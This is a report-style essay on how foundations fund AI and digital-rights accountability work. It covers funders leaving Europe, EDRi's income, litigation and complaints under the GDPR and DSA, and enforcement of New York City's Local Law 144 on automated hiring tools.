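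The pool's open call is likely to bring in organisations that are new to the subject. It is for projects in which the people affected by AI set the goals. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* says it is "actively seeking" applicants who have not usually seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI. Humanity AI says the aims also include challenging AI that doesn't serve communities, so a union could perhaps win money to contest its employer's scheduling software. An experienced legal group with no base in a school, workplace or arts organisation would find it harder to qualify.

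### Money for using AI

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, another large American funder, spends mainly on helping organisations use AI. It announced more than $75 million in AI grants for 2025, four times what Humanity AI's pool had committed by the autumn of 2026. Cheney (2025), in *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs*, counts 149 grants in 13 countries. The average grant was therefore about $500,000, the same size as most of the pool's first grants.

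The foundation says it wants to strengthen the institutions that shape how people use the technology. One grant went to Digital Green, which uses AI to advise small farmers, and another to Direct Relief, which uses machine learning to predict where people will need medical aid. A third went to the United Nations office for digital technologies to plan centres that would help poorer countries catch up. Of these three, only the UN grant comes close to governance, and none pays for enforcement, though the other 146 grants may divide differently.

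McGovern did this without abandoning AI ethics. It had already committed $40 million in 2021 to help non-profits use AI and data, and its president, Vilas Dhar, calls himself "an incredible optimist" about such tools. Like the new AI safety donors, McGovern can reduce accountability work's share of AI philanthropy without cutting funding for that work.

Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations should put safety testing ahead of adoption, and that they were pressing grantees "to prioritize efficiency over mission". On her account, a foundation can neglect both AI safety and present harms by paying charities to adopt software that nobody has tested properly, whereas the usual complaint is that AI safety draws money away from present harms.

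## Luminate and Open Society Foundations cut back in Europe

Europe is a more direct test of whether funders leave after a win, because the EU did pass broad technology laws. Two of the main funders of AI groups there decided to cut back, Luminate in 2021 and the Open Society Foundations in 2023.

### Luminate narrows its focus

Luminate belongs to the philanthropic group of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Three years after its launch, its leaders decided that its priorities had become "too numerous". They planned to expand its work in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and to end its domestic work in the United States, Western Europe, and Central and Eastern Europe by the end of 2023.

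Luminate cut funding for domestic work but said it would still fund projects in Europe and the United States that could bring about global or transnational change. A group fighting a surveillance programme in one country might therefore lose its grant, while a Brussels network working on EU law might keep its funding.

Luminate gave about two years' notice and promised to honour its existing commitments. It admitted that some fields relied on it and that leaving could "create challenges". It said the exits were no reflection on the grantees' work and were "solely driven by our need for greater focus". That explanation is plausible, although any funder would want to be polite to the groups it was leaving. Luminate was ending domestic work in whole regions, whatever the subject, so the exits don't look like a judgement on one law or campaign.

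### How much AI groups depended on a few foundations

In February 2023, ten months before Luminate's deadline, the European AI & Society Fund surveyed its 30 grantees about their finances. The survey was voluntary and confidential, because grantees feared that talking openly about money would hurt their chances of getting more funding. For the same review, Reinhardt interviewed 11 European foundations that had not yet joined the pool.

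That June, the European AI & Society Fund reported that two-thirds of the grantees also received money from at least one of the foundations behind the pool. A change of strategy at one of these foundations could therefore affect both a grantee's direct grant and its money from the pool. Grantees relied especially on Open Society, Luminate and Bosch, a German foundation, for core funding. Several grantees were already worried about strategy discussions at some of these funders.

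Many grantees said that without further money from the Fund they would have to significantly reduce or stop their AI work. Organisations from fields such as health, migration or the environment had safer finances, but this did not protect their AI work, because a migration charity, for example, can survive the end of an AI grant by returning to its earlier work.

The survey covered only the Fund's own grantees, so some overlap with its partner foundations was likely. Grantees also reported their income in different formats, which made the figures hard to compare. Their warnings were forecasts by people who needed grants. But the Fund published the review before Open Society told its Berlin staff about the cuts, so it identified the weakness without hindsight.

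### Open Society withdraws from much of its EU work

Open Society began making cuts before its board adopted the new operating model on 28 June 2023. In January it told its Barcelona staff that their office would close. On 20 July, Thorsten Klassen, director of the Berlin office, told his staff by email that the new direction meant ending "large parts of our current work within the European Union".

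Open Society Foundations proposed to cut 80% of its Berlin staff, according to *George Soros foundation's Europe staffers, grantees in disbelief* (Beaty, 2023). Employees said it also planned to cut at least 60% in Brussels. Fortune (2023) reported that the foundation was laying off 40% of its staff worldwide and had paused new grants until the following February. In August it wrote to its Hungarian grantees that it would end most of its EU activities from 2024.

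Klassen's email partly explained the cuts by saying that the EU already paid for work on human rights and pluralism, so Open Society wanted to use its money elsewhere. About a month later, Open Society's chair, Alex Soros, wrote in Politico that "We are not leaving" and that the foundation's priorities in Europe were moving east. He promised to keep supporting its foundations in Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkans, and to do more for the Roma. The wider reorganisation was meant to make the foundation more nimble and able to give larger grants over several years, according to Devex's *US-based OSF staff protest restructuring amid layoffs, office closures*.

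These reasons are compatible. But the new model organised the foundation's work around "opportunities" that its leaders had not yet chosen, and staff asked how the leaders could already know that the EU work would not be among them.

Grantees objected to the decision itself. Márta Pardavi of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, saw no justification for reducing support while the rule of law was eroding in Hungary and Poland. Alberto Alemanno, a law professor at HEC Paris, feared that donors opposed to abortion and LGBT rights would gain influence more easily. Staff and grantees also said that Open Society would be hard to replace because it provided flexible funding quickly, offered legal research and advice, and lobbied EU institutions itself.

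Grantees disputed the argument about public money, which was the easiest to check. Tamás Dombos of Háttér Társaság, a Hungarian LGBTQ group, said it was "certainly not true" of his government and his issue, according to Telex's *It does not affect us well, but the situation is not dramatic* (2023). The Fund's review had also found practical obstacles. One EU call for rights projects had €16 million for five priorities, with a minimum grant of €75,000, and some AI groups did not apply because the paperwork was too heavy.

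Public funding has also proved unreliable since then. In 2026 the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) announced that it had lost its European Commission funding. ENAR had been negotiating an operating grant, a form of core funding, for 2026 to 2028.

### How the exits line up with the laws

When Luminate announced its exit, the EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had applied since 2018, but the two big platform laws had not yet passed. In January 2022 the European Parliament voted on its version of the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content and advertising. That March, negotiators agreed on the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology companies (EDRi, 2023). Open Society made its decision after both had become law but a year before the EU adopted the AI Act.

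Neither foundation cited any of these laws as a reason for leaving. The Open Society staff who mentioned them were arguing for staying. They told Beaty that work on the platform law and the AI proposal was pressing and ongoing.

In December 2024, the foundation's president, Binaifer Nowrojee, gave an explanation closer to the critics' account. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Soros's Open Society Foundations Say They Remain Focused on Human Rights* (2024), she said the foundation had retreated from areas "where huge achievements were made" because the movements there had grown stronger, and added, "You want philanthropy to be getting out of stuff."

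Nowrojee clearly approves of leaving after success, but she was speaking about cuts around the world, including the end of a public health programme, and did not name any law. She also gave this explanation almost 17 months after the email to Berlin. It does not fit AI groups well, since the Fund had just described them as "financially precarious".

Whatever the funders' reasons, the timing could harm enforcement. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, a month after Klassen's email and four months before Luminate's deadline. Groups that wanted to file complaints under the new law had to look for money just as two of their main funders were cutting back.

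### What happened to the grantees

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, publishes how much each funder gives it. The table combines its accounts for 2022 to 2025, published in EDRi (2023), EDRi (2024), EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and EDRi (2026). The Open Society column includes two of its branches that EDRi lists separately. The Luminate column leaves out smaller grants from Omidyar Network.

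| Year | Luminate | Open Society | Both as share of income | Total income | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €202,000 | €387,000 | 31% | €1.87 million | 15 |
| 2023 | €334,000 | €311,000 | 30% | €2.16 million | 17 |
| 2024 | €118,000 | €150,000 | 12% | €2.15 million | 18 |
| 2025 | €71,000 | €215,000 | 12% | €2.47 million | 20 |

The two foundations together gave EDRi 58% less in 2024 than in 2023, but its total income fell by less than 1% because other foundations made up most of the difference. The Dutch foundation Adessium and Stiftung Mercator each more than doubled their support. The MacArthur Foundation made a three-year, $600,000 grant for work that included AI governance and enforcing platform law. EDRi's advocacy spending fell 8% in 2024 and recovered the next year.

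Open Society did not stop funding EDRi completely either. Its support rose again in 2025, mainly because its legal branch, the Open Society Justice Initiative, gave more. That branch also paid for grants that EDRi passed on to its members for work on secure communications.

Most of the growth in EDRi's income in 2025 came from companies. Vodafone Germany gave €250,000, more than any foundation did. Corporate donations rose from €54,000 in 2023 to €417,000 in 2025, while foundations' share of EDRi's income fell from 87% to 72%. EDRi has campaigned against letting telecoms companies charge online services for reaching their customers, so Vodafone has a commercial interest in some of its work. The donation doesn't prove that EDRi has softened its views, but foundation money is meant to keep campaigners from depending on companies with such an interest.

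EDRi was also better placed than most to replace lost grants. It is more than 20 years old, and the Fund's review called it an "anchor" organisation. Some smaller groups needed its help. EDRi gave more than €200,000 to members and partners in 2025, up from €85,300 a year earlier. Some of this was "critical stopgap funding" to cover running costs. Six organisations, including La Quadrature du Net in France and Statewatch in the United Kingdom, received grants from the part of EDRi's scheme that included stopgap funding. EDRi attributes the need for help to a worldwide squeeze on civil society funding and does not connect these grants to Luminate or Open Society.

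The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, one of the smaller groups that had relied on Open Society, was still doing enforcement work two years later. It had received €158,913 from the foundation in 2023. EDRi's report on 2025 describes the group's complaint to the Austrian data protection authority about police use of facial recognition on climate protesters. The group may have had to give up other work.

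Hungarian groups outside the AI field were mostly calm about Open Society's withdrawal when Telex contacted them in August 2023. Open Society had provided 15–20% of Transparency International Hungary's income in recent years, about 10% of Háttér Társaság's income the year before, and 2% of the budget of Menedék, which helps migrants. The investigative newsroom Átlátszó had a budget of around 200 million forints, of which about 30 million a year came from Soros's foundations. Its editor had expected the withdrawal for a year or two and had built up small donations from readers.

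These groups spoke within days of receiving the news, so their confidence was partly a prediction. Dombos worried less about the amount than about losing a donor that let his group spend the money on whatever it needed most. A new project grant of the same size would not give the group that freedom.

The British media organisation openDemocracy cut jobs and told the journalists' union that some major funders had changed their priorities after strategic reviews. It also mentioned inflation, weaker endowments and funders putting off decisions before elections. Mediaite's *'Bad Day For Good Journalism'* names Open Society's retreat from European projects as one of the pressures, but with so many causes, nobody can say how many of the job cuts it caused. None of these cases involves an AI group that closed because Luminate or Open Society left.

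### Luminate pays for what follows the law

After the AI Act passed, Luminate gave the European AI & Society Fund $1 million to help more organisations develop the skills for long-term work on AI and to amplify the voices of people at risk of algorithmic discrimination. The Fund said in *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work* that it would equip civil society to make the AI Act and the two platform laws "deliver meaningful accountability". The Fund also makes grants for enforcing the AI Act.

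Luminate announced its retreat from domestic work before the platform laws and the AI Act had passed, and put new money into European AI work afterward, which is nearly the opposite of what critics predict. Luminate had never promised to leave EU-wide work, so the grant does not contradict its earlier decision.

Luminate now seems to work in Europe partly because of the laws there. Its policy and litigation team operates "primarily in Europe", which Luminate believes has the world's strongest rules on large technology companies. The team wants to stop platforms from using people's data to amplify harmful and illegal content. It makes grants, backs lawsuits and works with campaigners who can build public support for enforcement. Three of the nine people it lists work on litigation. Media Defence, a partner organisation, summarises Luminate's current strategy as digital rights, fair digital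 markets and a stronger information ecosystem.

National groups benefit less directly from this approach, and the pooled funds may matter more to them. The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2023-2025*, updated in 2024, noted "strategic shifts among key partners" but growing interest in AI among funders. Eighteen funders later pledged €10 million to the Fund. The Fund had awarded €13.6 million in 27 countries since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. In 2024 the MacArthur Foundation gave Civitates $300,000 over two years for its technology programme, which supports groups pressing national authorities to enforce the Digital Services Act.

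## Funded enforcement of European data and platform law

Two European technology laws have applied long enough to show what foundation money can achieve after a law passes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to see what a company holds on them, and lets national authorities fine violators. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Much of the software that ranks, scores or monitors people falls under one or both laws.

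More than 300 EU and national bodies share enforcement of the DSA, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. Many lack the staff, expertise or independence to act consistently, as the technology analyst Maria Koomen said in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights they need to spot violations and complain to the agency, a court or Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. Patrols spend time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong and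 miss violations outside the sample, while complainants bear much of the cost of fire-alarm oversight.

The same distinction applies to regulators that oversee companies. A data protection authority patrols when it audits a whole industry, and it answers an alarm when a courier complains about a delivery app. But alarms work poorly when victims can't see the harm, as when a job applicant doesn't know that software marked her down. Someone has to investigate before victims can complain, and they can rarely pay for that themselves.

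Europe's new technology laws rely on civil society to do this investigative work, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Closing the expertise gap*. The laws do not guarantee funding for it.

### From suspicion to remedy

The first step in enforcement is to gather evidence. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German organisation that brings civil rights cases, suspected that the state was breaking privacy law by searching asylum seekers' phones. With a grant from the Digital Freedom Fund, it spent 2019 and 2020 studying the searches and concluded that they violated privacy and produced little useful information.

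A case also needs a claimant with the legal right to bring it. GFF supported three refugees who were willing to sue the German state even though they depended on it for protection. An organisation can sometimes sue in its own name. Dutch law allows this for collective claims if the organisation has first tried to settle through talks with the defendant.

The claimant then files a lawsuit or complains to a regulator. The refugees supported by GFF sued in May 2020, and 13 months later a Berlin court ruled that the search of an Afghan asylum seeker's phone had been unlawful. Complaining to a regulator is usually cheaper because the authority investigates, but the complainant loses control of the timetable.

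Appeals can take longer than the original case. In 2018 GFF and Austria's epicenter.works began parallel challenges to the mass processing of air passengers' data. A German court ruled in GFF's favour in December 2022, but the Austrian case was still undecided in late 2024. Appeals can also undo wins. In 2023 a Slovak court found that the state had discriminated against a Romani girl who lacked the technology for online lessons, but a higher court overturned the ruling a year later.

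Finally, someone has to check that the losing party complies. This step gets the least money, according to figures in Digital Freedom Fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025).

| Type of grant | Grants, 2018–2024 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research before a case | 41 | €28,592 | €72,653 |
| Litigation, with support through several courts | 57 | €43,756 | €164,877 |
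| Litigation in one court | 21 | €37,191 | €134,923 |
| Emergency litigation | 5 | €6,197 | €9,817 |
| Follow-up after a case | 1 | €15,774 | €15,774 |

The fund began paying for follow-up only in 2023, through a pilot, and some litigation grants probably cover it too. Still, one follow-up grant in 125 suggests that even a specialist in enforcement finds it easier to fund a case than the work that follows. The grants are also only the fund's contributions, and other donors or the organisation itself may cover part of a case's cost.

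### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The clearest result under the DSA came from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. The DSA entitles Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that isn't tailored to them. Meta offered one, but switched people back to the tailored feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom first filed a complaint under the DSA. After the Dutch government fell in June 2025, the group asked a court for an urgent order so that voters would have control over their feeds before the October election.

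It sued in September and won on 2 October. The judge gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices permanent and easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 per day of non-compliance, up to €5 million. Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months. On 28 October the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. The election took place the next day, so people voted without the changes.

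Meta introduced the new design on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling and much sooner than it had estimated. About 4% of users had to wait for it until at least mid-March. Bits of Freedom (2026) reported that Meta dropped all its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing and contested only procedural points.

On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta would have reached the old limit after 50 days, which the judges thought was too weak an incentive for a company of its size. The judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), also shows how little a winner can recover. The court rejected the group's claim for its full legal costs and ordered Meta to pay €4,697 towards the cost of the appeal and the earlier suspension hearing.

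The pooled fund Civitates was one of Bits of Freedom's funders. Its *Annual Report 2025* calls the case the first in which a civil society organisation has legally forced a platform to change its design, and lists the group among those receiving general support over two years. Civitates did not tie this money to the lawsuit, but such support helps a group keep the staff who can bring one at short notice.

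The victory covers only the Netherlands, and it isn't final. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court and announced a full trial on whether it broke the DSA. Fabbri (2026) writes in *Ineffective by design* that a decision in Meta's favour could bring back the old feed. He notes that the European Commission, the main enforcer for large platforms, has still not explained how they should design this choice, and thinks private lawsuits may partly fill the gap. He also wonders how many people will use the option.

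### Complaints under the GDPR

Reversing.works investigates how apps treat workers. In 2022, then called Tracking Exposed, it complained to Italy's data protection authority about the delivery company Glovo. It had evidence that Glovo tracked couriers outside their shifts and kept hidden scores on them. In November 2024 the authority fined Glovo €5 million and ordered it to correct its practices.

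The Digital Freedom Fund, which supported the case, reports that the authority took the group's findings into account. This is good evidence that the research mattered, though it doesn't show that the authority would have missed the breaches without it. The fine was larger than all the grants the fund had made by the end of that year combined, but the people who investigate don't get reimbursed from fines.

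In Norway, the fund's grant came after the data protection authority had already fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner (about €5.8 million) for sharing sensitive data with other companies. Grindr appealed in early 2022, and the grant helped the Norwegian Consumer Council and noyb, an Austrian privacy group, intervene in the appeal. The appeals board upheld the fine in September 2023. It might have done so anyway, but the regulator did not have to defend its decision alone against a company with much to lose.

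A third project won in one country and lost in another. From 2019 Britain's Open Rights Group worked with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the Polish group Panoptykon against real-time bidding, in which advertisers receive data about a person and bid to show them an advert. They and their partners complained to 21 authorities in the EU. In February 2022 the Belgian authority ruled that consent banners from IAB Europe, the industry's trade body, were illegal. IAB Europe lost at the EU's Court of Justice two years later.

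In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office closed Open Rights Group's complaint, and in November 2021 a tribunal refused to order it reopened. The fund points out that the regulator called the complaint "central" to shaping its plans for the industry. The complaint had that influence but ended without a remedy.

### What happens when regulators are slow

noyb has had more experience of waiting than most. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, it filed four complaints about "forced consent", where people must accept data processing to use a service. noyb (2022) reported that the Irish authority still hadn't issued a final decision after three years and eight months. Ireland matters because the authority in the country of a company's European headquarters normally leads on cross-border cases, and many large technology companies have theirs in Dublin. In January 2023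 the Irish regulator finally fined Meta €390 million over two of the complaints.

Such delays were common. By the law's fifth anniversary, noyb had brought more than 800 cases, and authorities had left over 85% of them undecided, according to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023). noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023) covers one batch of complaints, about websites that used Google or Meta tools to send data abroad. By August 2023, noyb had won nine of these cases and lost one, and 73 were pending. The authority had stopped investigating another ten, mostly after the website stopped using the tool, so some of these complaints may have achieved what noyb wanted without a decision.

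Enforcing even a simple request for personal data can take years. According to Pulse-Z's *A case that took five years*, noyb complained in Austria that YouTube hadn't given a user access to his own data, and got a decision without a fine more than five years later. noyb accused Google of dragging out the case by insisting that it belonged in Ireland. Austrian law sets a six-month limit, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, says in noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* that he has never seen the authority meet it.

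Drivers who sought similar information through the courts got an answer sooner. Worker Info Exchange, which helps them obtain their data, received a research grant from the Digital Freedom Fund in 2021. In April 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber and Ola Cabs to tell workers how automated decisions affected their work and pay. The court and regulatory cases arose in different countries, so they are not a direct comparison of courts and regulators.

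noyb chooses difficult opponents and has an interest in showing how badly authorities perform. Official figures look better. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, counted 572 final decisions in cross-border procedures in 2025, and national authorities issued €1.15 billion in fines that year, according to the EDPB. On the other hand, noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) draws on the board's own statistics. A low rate doesn't prove neglect, because some complaints are unfounded and an authority can order changes without a fine.

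A foundation can therefore pay for an excellent complaint and still see no result for years. If an authority already has a backlog, more complaints may only lengthen it. The same money might achieve more if it funded court cases or a campaign to get the authority more staff.

### The Digital Freedom Fund's record

By November 2025, the Digital Freedom Fund had awarded €5 million through nearly 150 grants since 2018, or about €33,000 each. That month it made 13 grants worth €370,000 (Vink, 2025, *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants*). They averaged about €28,000, probably less than it costs to employ an experienced lawyer for a year in Amsterdam or Berlin. Another 16 grants in June 2026 averaged about €31,000 and brought the total to €5.5 million (Vink, 2026, *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights*).

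Most of the recipients in June had never received money from the fund before, but 68 of the 86 applications also came from organisations it had never funded. Newcomers received grants roughly in proportion to how often they applied, so their majority among recipients does not by itself show that the fund prefers novelty.

Demand for support from the Digital Freedom Fund has grown much faster than its budget. The fund received 132 applications in 2025, up from 85 the year before. Reviewers rated 85 of the 132 positively, but the fund could support only 18%, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some of the growth comes from the fund's own efforts to interest new groups in litigation, so it doesn't necessarily mean that other funders have left.

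The fund also surveyed applicants to find out what happened when it turned them down. Thomas Vink, who runs its grantmaking, sent the survey to 240 recent applicants in mid-2026. Of the 81 who replied, about three-quarters had been unsuccessful. *DFF Helps Fill a Critical Funding Gap* (Vink, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the rejected projects did not go ahead. This is unusually direct evidence of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it.

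It probably overstates that difference for the projects the fund did support, because the fund's reviewers liked those best and other donors might have liked them too. Applicants also know that a pessimistic answer helps the case for more funding. But even if half of the funded projects would have found money elsewhere, the other half would be a substantial return on a budget of less than €1 million a year.

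Research grants also seem to lead to cases. Of 36 completed projects, 25 had led to legal action or plans for a case, and 12 of those 25 drew on other sources of money. The remaining 11 aren't necessarily failures, since good research sometimes shows that a case would lose.

Results are harder to add up because they include more than court victories. By the end of 2024 the fund had logged 221 outcomes, of which 179 met its standards of evidence. Only 44% of these concerned law and policy. Others included new alliances between organisations and shifts in public opinion.

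### Early lessons from the DSA

Civil society groups had more influence in the first year of DSA enforcement than many of them had expected. Iwańska and colleagues at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed that year in their 2024 report on the AI Act. They found that the Commission's enforcement team was unusually open to outside groups and had used several of the groups' recommendations in investigations or draft rules. The groups had coordinated well, and officials needed expertise on a law that nobody had applied before.

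This success created more work, because the Commission came to expect research and legal analysis from organisations that had raised their money for campaigning. Many of these organisations found it hard to get funding once the law had passed. Groups in Central, Eastern and Southern Europe had particular trouble paying for work with national regulators. Some organisations borrowed data scientists who worked for little or nothing, but they doubted that this could last.

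Access also depended heavily on personal relationships in Brussels, and some groups worried they might lose it if they criticised the Commission. Iwańska and colleagues relied on a survey, four interviews and their own experience. Their findings are better evidence of which groups gained access than of whether platforms changed their behaviour.

Later work has come closer to that. In 2026 AI Forensics, a research group that Civitates supports, documented how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was producing sexualised images of women and minors. Authorities opened formal investigations into X, the platform that hosts Grok, and the company added some safeguards, which Civitates' *February 2026 newsletter* (2026) calls inadequate. Regulators might have acted without the study, since anyone using X could have come across such images, but methodical testing gives them more evidence than a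 few screenshots would.

Much of the work is less visible. Point de Contact, another Civitates grantee, is a "trusted flagger" in France, so platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content. In 2025 it received 122,317 reports from the public and its partners but could process only 79,691. It judged 45,086 items illegal, and most of its notices to hosting companies concerned the sexual exploitation of children. More staff would let it process more of the backlog, so the effect of extra money is easier to predict here than in a lawsuit.

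### Who could pay for technical skills

The European AI & Society Fund and Civitates commissioned a study of how to get more people with technical skills into this work. The brief, the European AI & Society Fund's *Strengthening technical expertise in civil society in Europe* (2025), offered up to €13,500 for about 20 days of research. The funds published the study, *Closing the expertise gap*, in February 2026. It concludes that too few organisations have the skills to examine technology and gather evidence that regulators can use.

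The two funds want foundations to follow American examples and pay for coalitions that bring technologists and civil society together. They also ask organisations to become better places for technologists to work, and ask technologists to offer their skills. Both funds support groups that would benefit from these recommendations, but they don't argue that philanthropy should cover the whole cost. Civitates says public money is essential because Europe has so few foundations that fund technology work.

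Their most specific proposal is to give civil society a share of the fees and fines that platforms pay under the DSA. Even a small share would provide substantial funding. The Commission fined X €120 million at the end of 2025, and 1% of that would exceed everything the Digital Freedom Fund granted that year.

The proposal has drawbacks. If the Commission chose the recipients, groups that already worry about criticising it would have another reason to keep quiet. An independent body could distribute the money instead, but companies would still say that their accusers profit from each fine. Fines also arrive irregularly, and companies can contest them in court for years, but groups that monitor platforms must pay salaries every month. The annual fee would be steadier, but the DSA ties it to the Commission's supervision costs, so the EU would probably have to amend the law to share the money.

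## New York City's hiring algorithm law and newer state laws

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools. In the first two years of enforcement, the city received only two complaints about such tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). European data protection authorities, by contrast, have a backlog of complaints. Researchers and state auditors have both examined whether employers obey the New York law, so it is a good case for asking whether weak enforcement comes from a lack of foundation money or from something else.

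### What employers must do

New York City enacted the law in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) held two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules, postponed enforcement twice and began it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses statistics or AI to score, rank or sort people who apply for a job or a promotion.

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and what it assesses. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for the public, explains that a software vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible if nobody does. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

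The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30%, experience 40% and an interview 30%, so it doesn't. An applicant can't see these weights and so can't tell which company needs an audit.

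DCWP heard objections to this definition before it adopted the rule. Data & Society, a research institute that receives foundation money, warned in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft covered too few tools. Other advocacy groups, employers, law firms and software developers also commented. The definition was therefore weak even though civil society took part in the rulemaking.

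### How an audit measures bias

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its candidates that the tool selected, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The table shows four of the 14 combined groups in an example from DCWP's rule.

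| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest selection rate in this example, at 52.2% (215 of 412). The rate for Black men is 42.0% (95 of 226), and dividing it by the rate for White men gives a ratio of 0.806. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

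Only the last group falls below 0.8, and it has 17 members. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because small groups produce unstable figures, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still include that group's size and selection rate.

Some tools give each candidate a score instead of selecting anyone. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can miss large differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the two rates are equal. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, the required calculation won't show that difference.

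Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's rule includes a sample audit of a "culture fit" tool in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The rules also leave it to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing.

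### Why the city depends on complaints

Employers post audits on their own websites, and the city keeps no central register of them. Job applicants can't sue under Local Law 144. They can complain to DCWP, which asks for a description of the job, the name and type of tool, any notice they received and the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice will seldom know these details, so the employers that ignore the law completely are the hardest to report.

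DCWP recorded 2,494 complaints in 2025 under the worker protection laws it enforces, such as those on paid time off and work schedules, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*. Workers notice when their pay or time off is missing. This suggests that DCWP receives few complaints about hiring algorithms more because violations are hard to see than because people are reluctant to contact the department.

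Sources disagree about whether DCWP has to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early results, says the law gives the department no power to start investigations on its own. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that state auditors later concluded that the law does allow such investigations and that DCWP rarely conducted them. DCWP defended its approach by citing limited resources, which suggests that the approach was at least partly due to choice and money.

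DCWP had few resources. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that it was not an expert on AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this.

### What 155 students found

Researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports wrote *Null Compliance*. They trained 155 Cornell students to look for audits and notices the way a job applicant would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Only 26 replied, but the emails led to two more audits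 being found.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the requirements. The sample overrepresented employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it is weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. It also came from a list that included employers the researchers already knew from an earlier search for audits, which probably made posted audits look more common than they were.

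The study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit online may not use a hiring tool, or may give the tool's output too little weight for the law to apply. It may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the rules allow, and the students wouldn't have seen them because they didn't submit applications. If the law does cover the employer's tool, other explanations involve a violation. The employer may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have received a bad result and decided not to publish it.

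The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can't find evidence that an employer complied, but they also can't tell whether it had to. They can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers used tools that the law covers. If half of the 267 employers advertising city jobs did, the 14 posted audits would mean a rate of about 10%. If only 16 did, the rate would be nearly 90%. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

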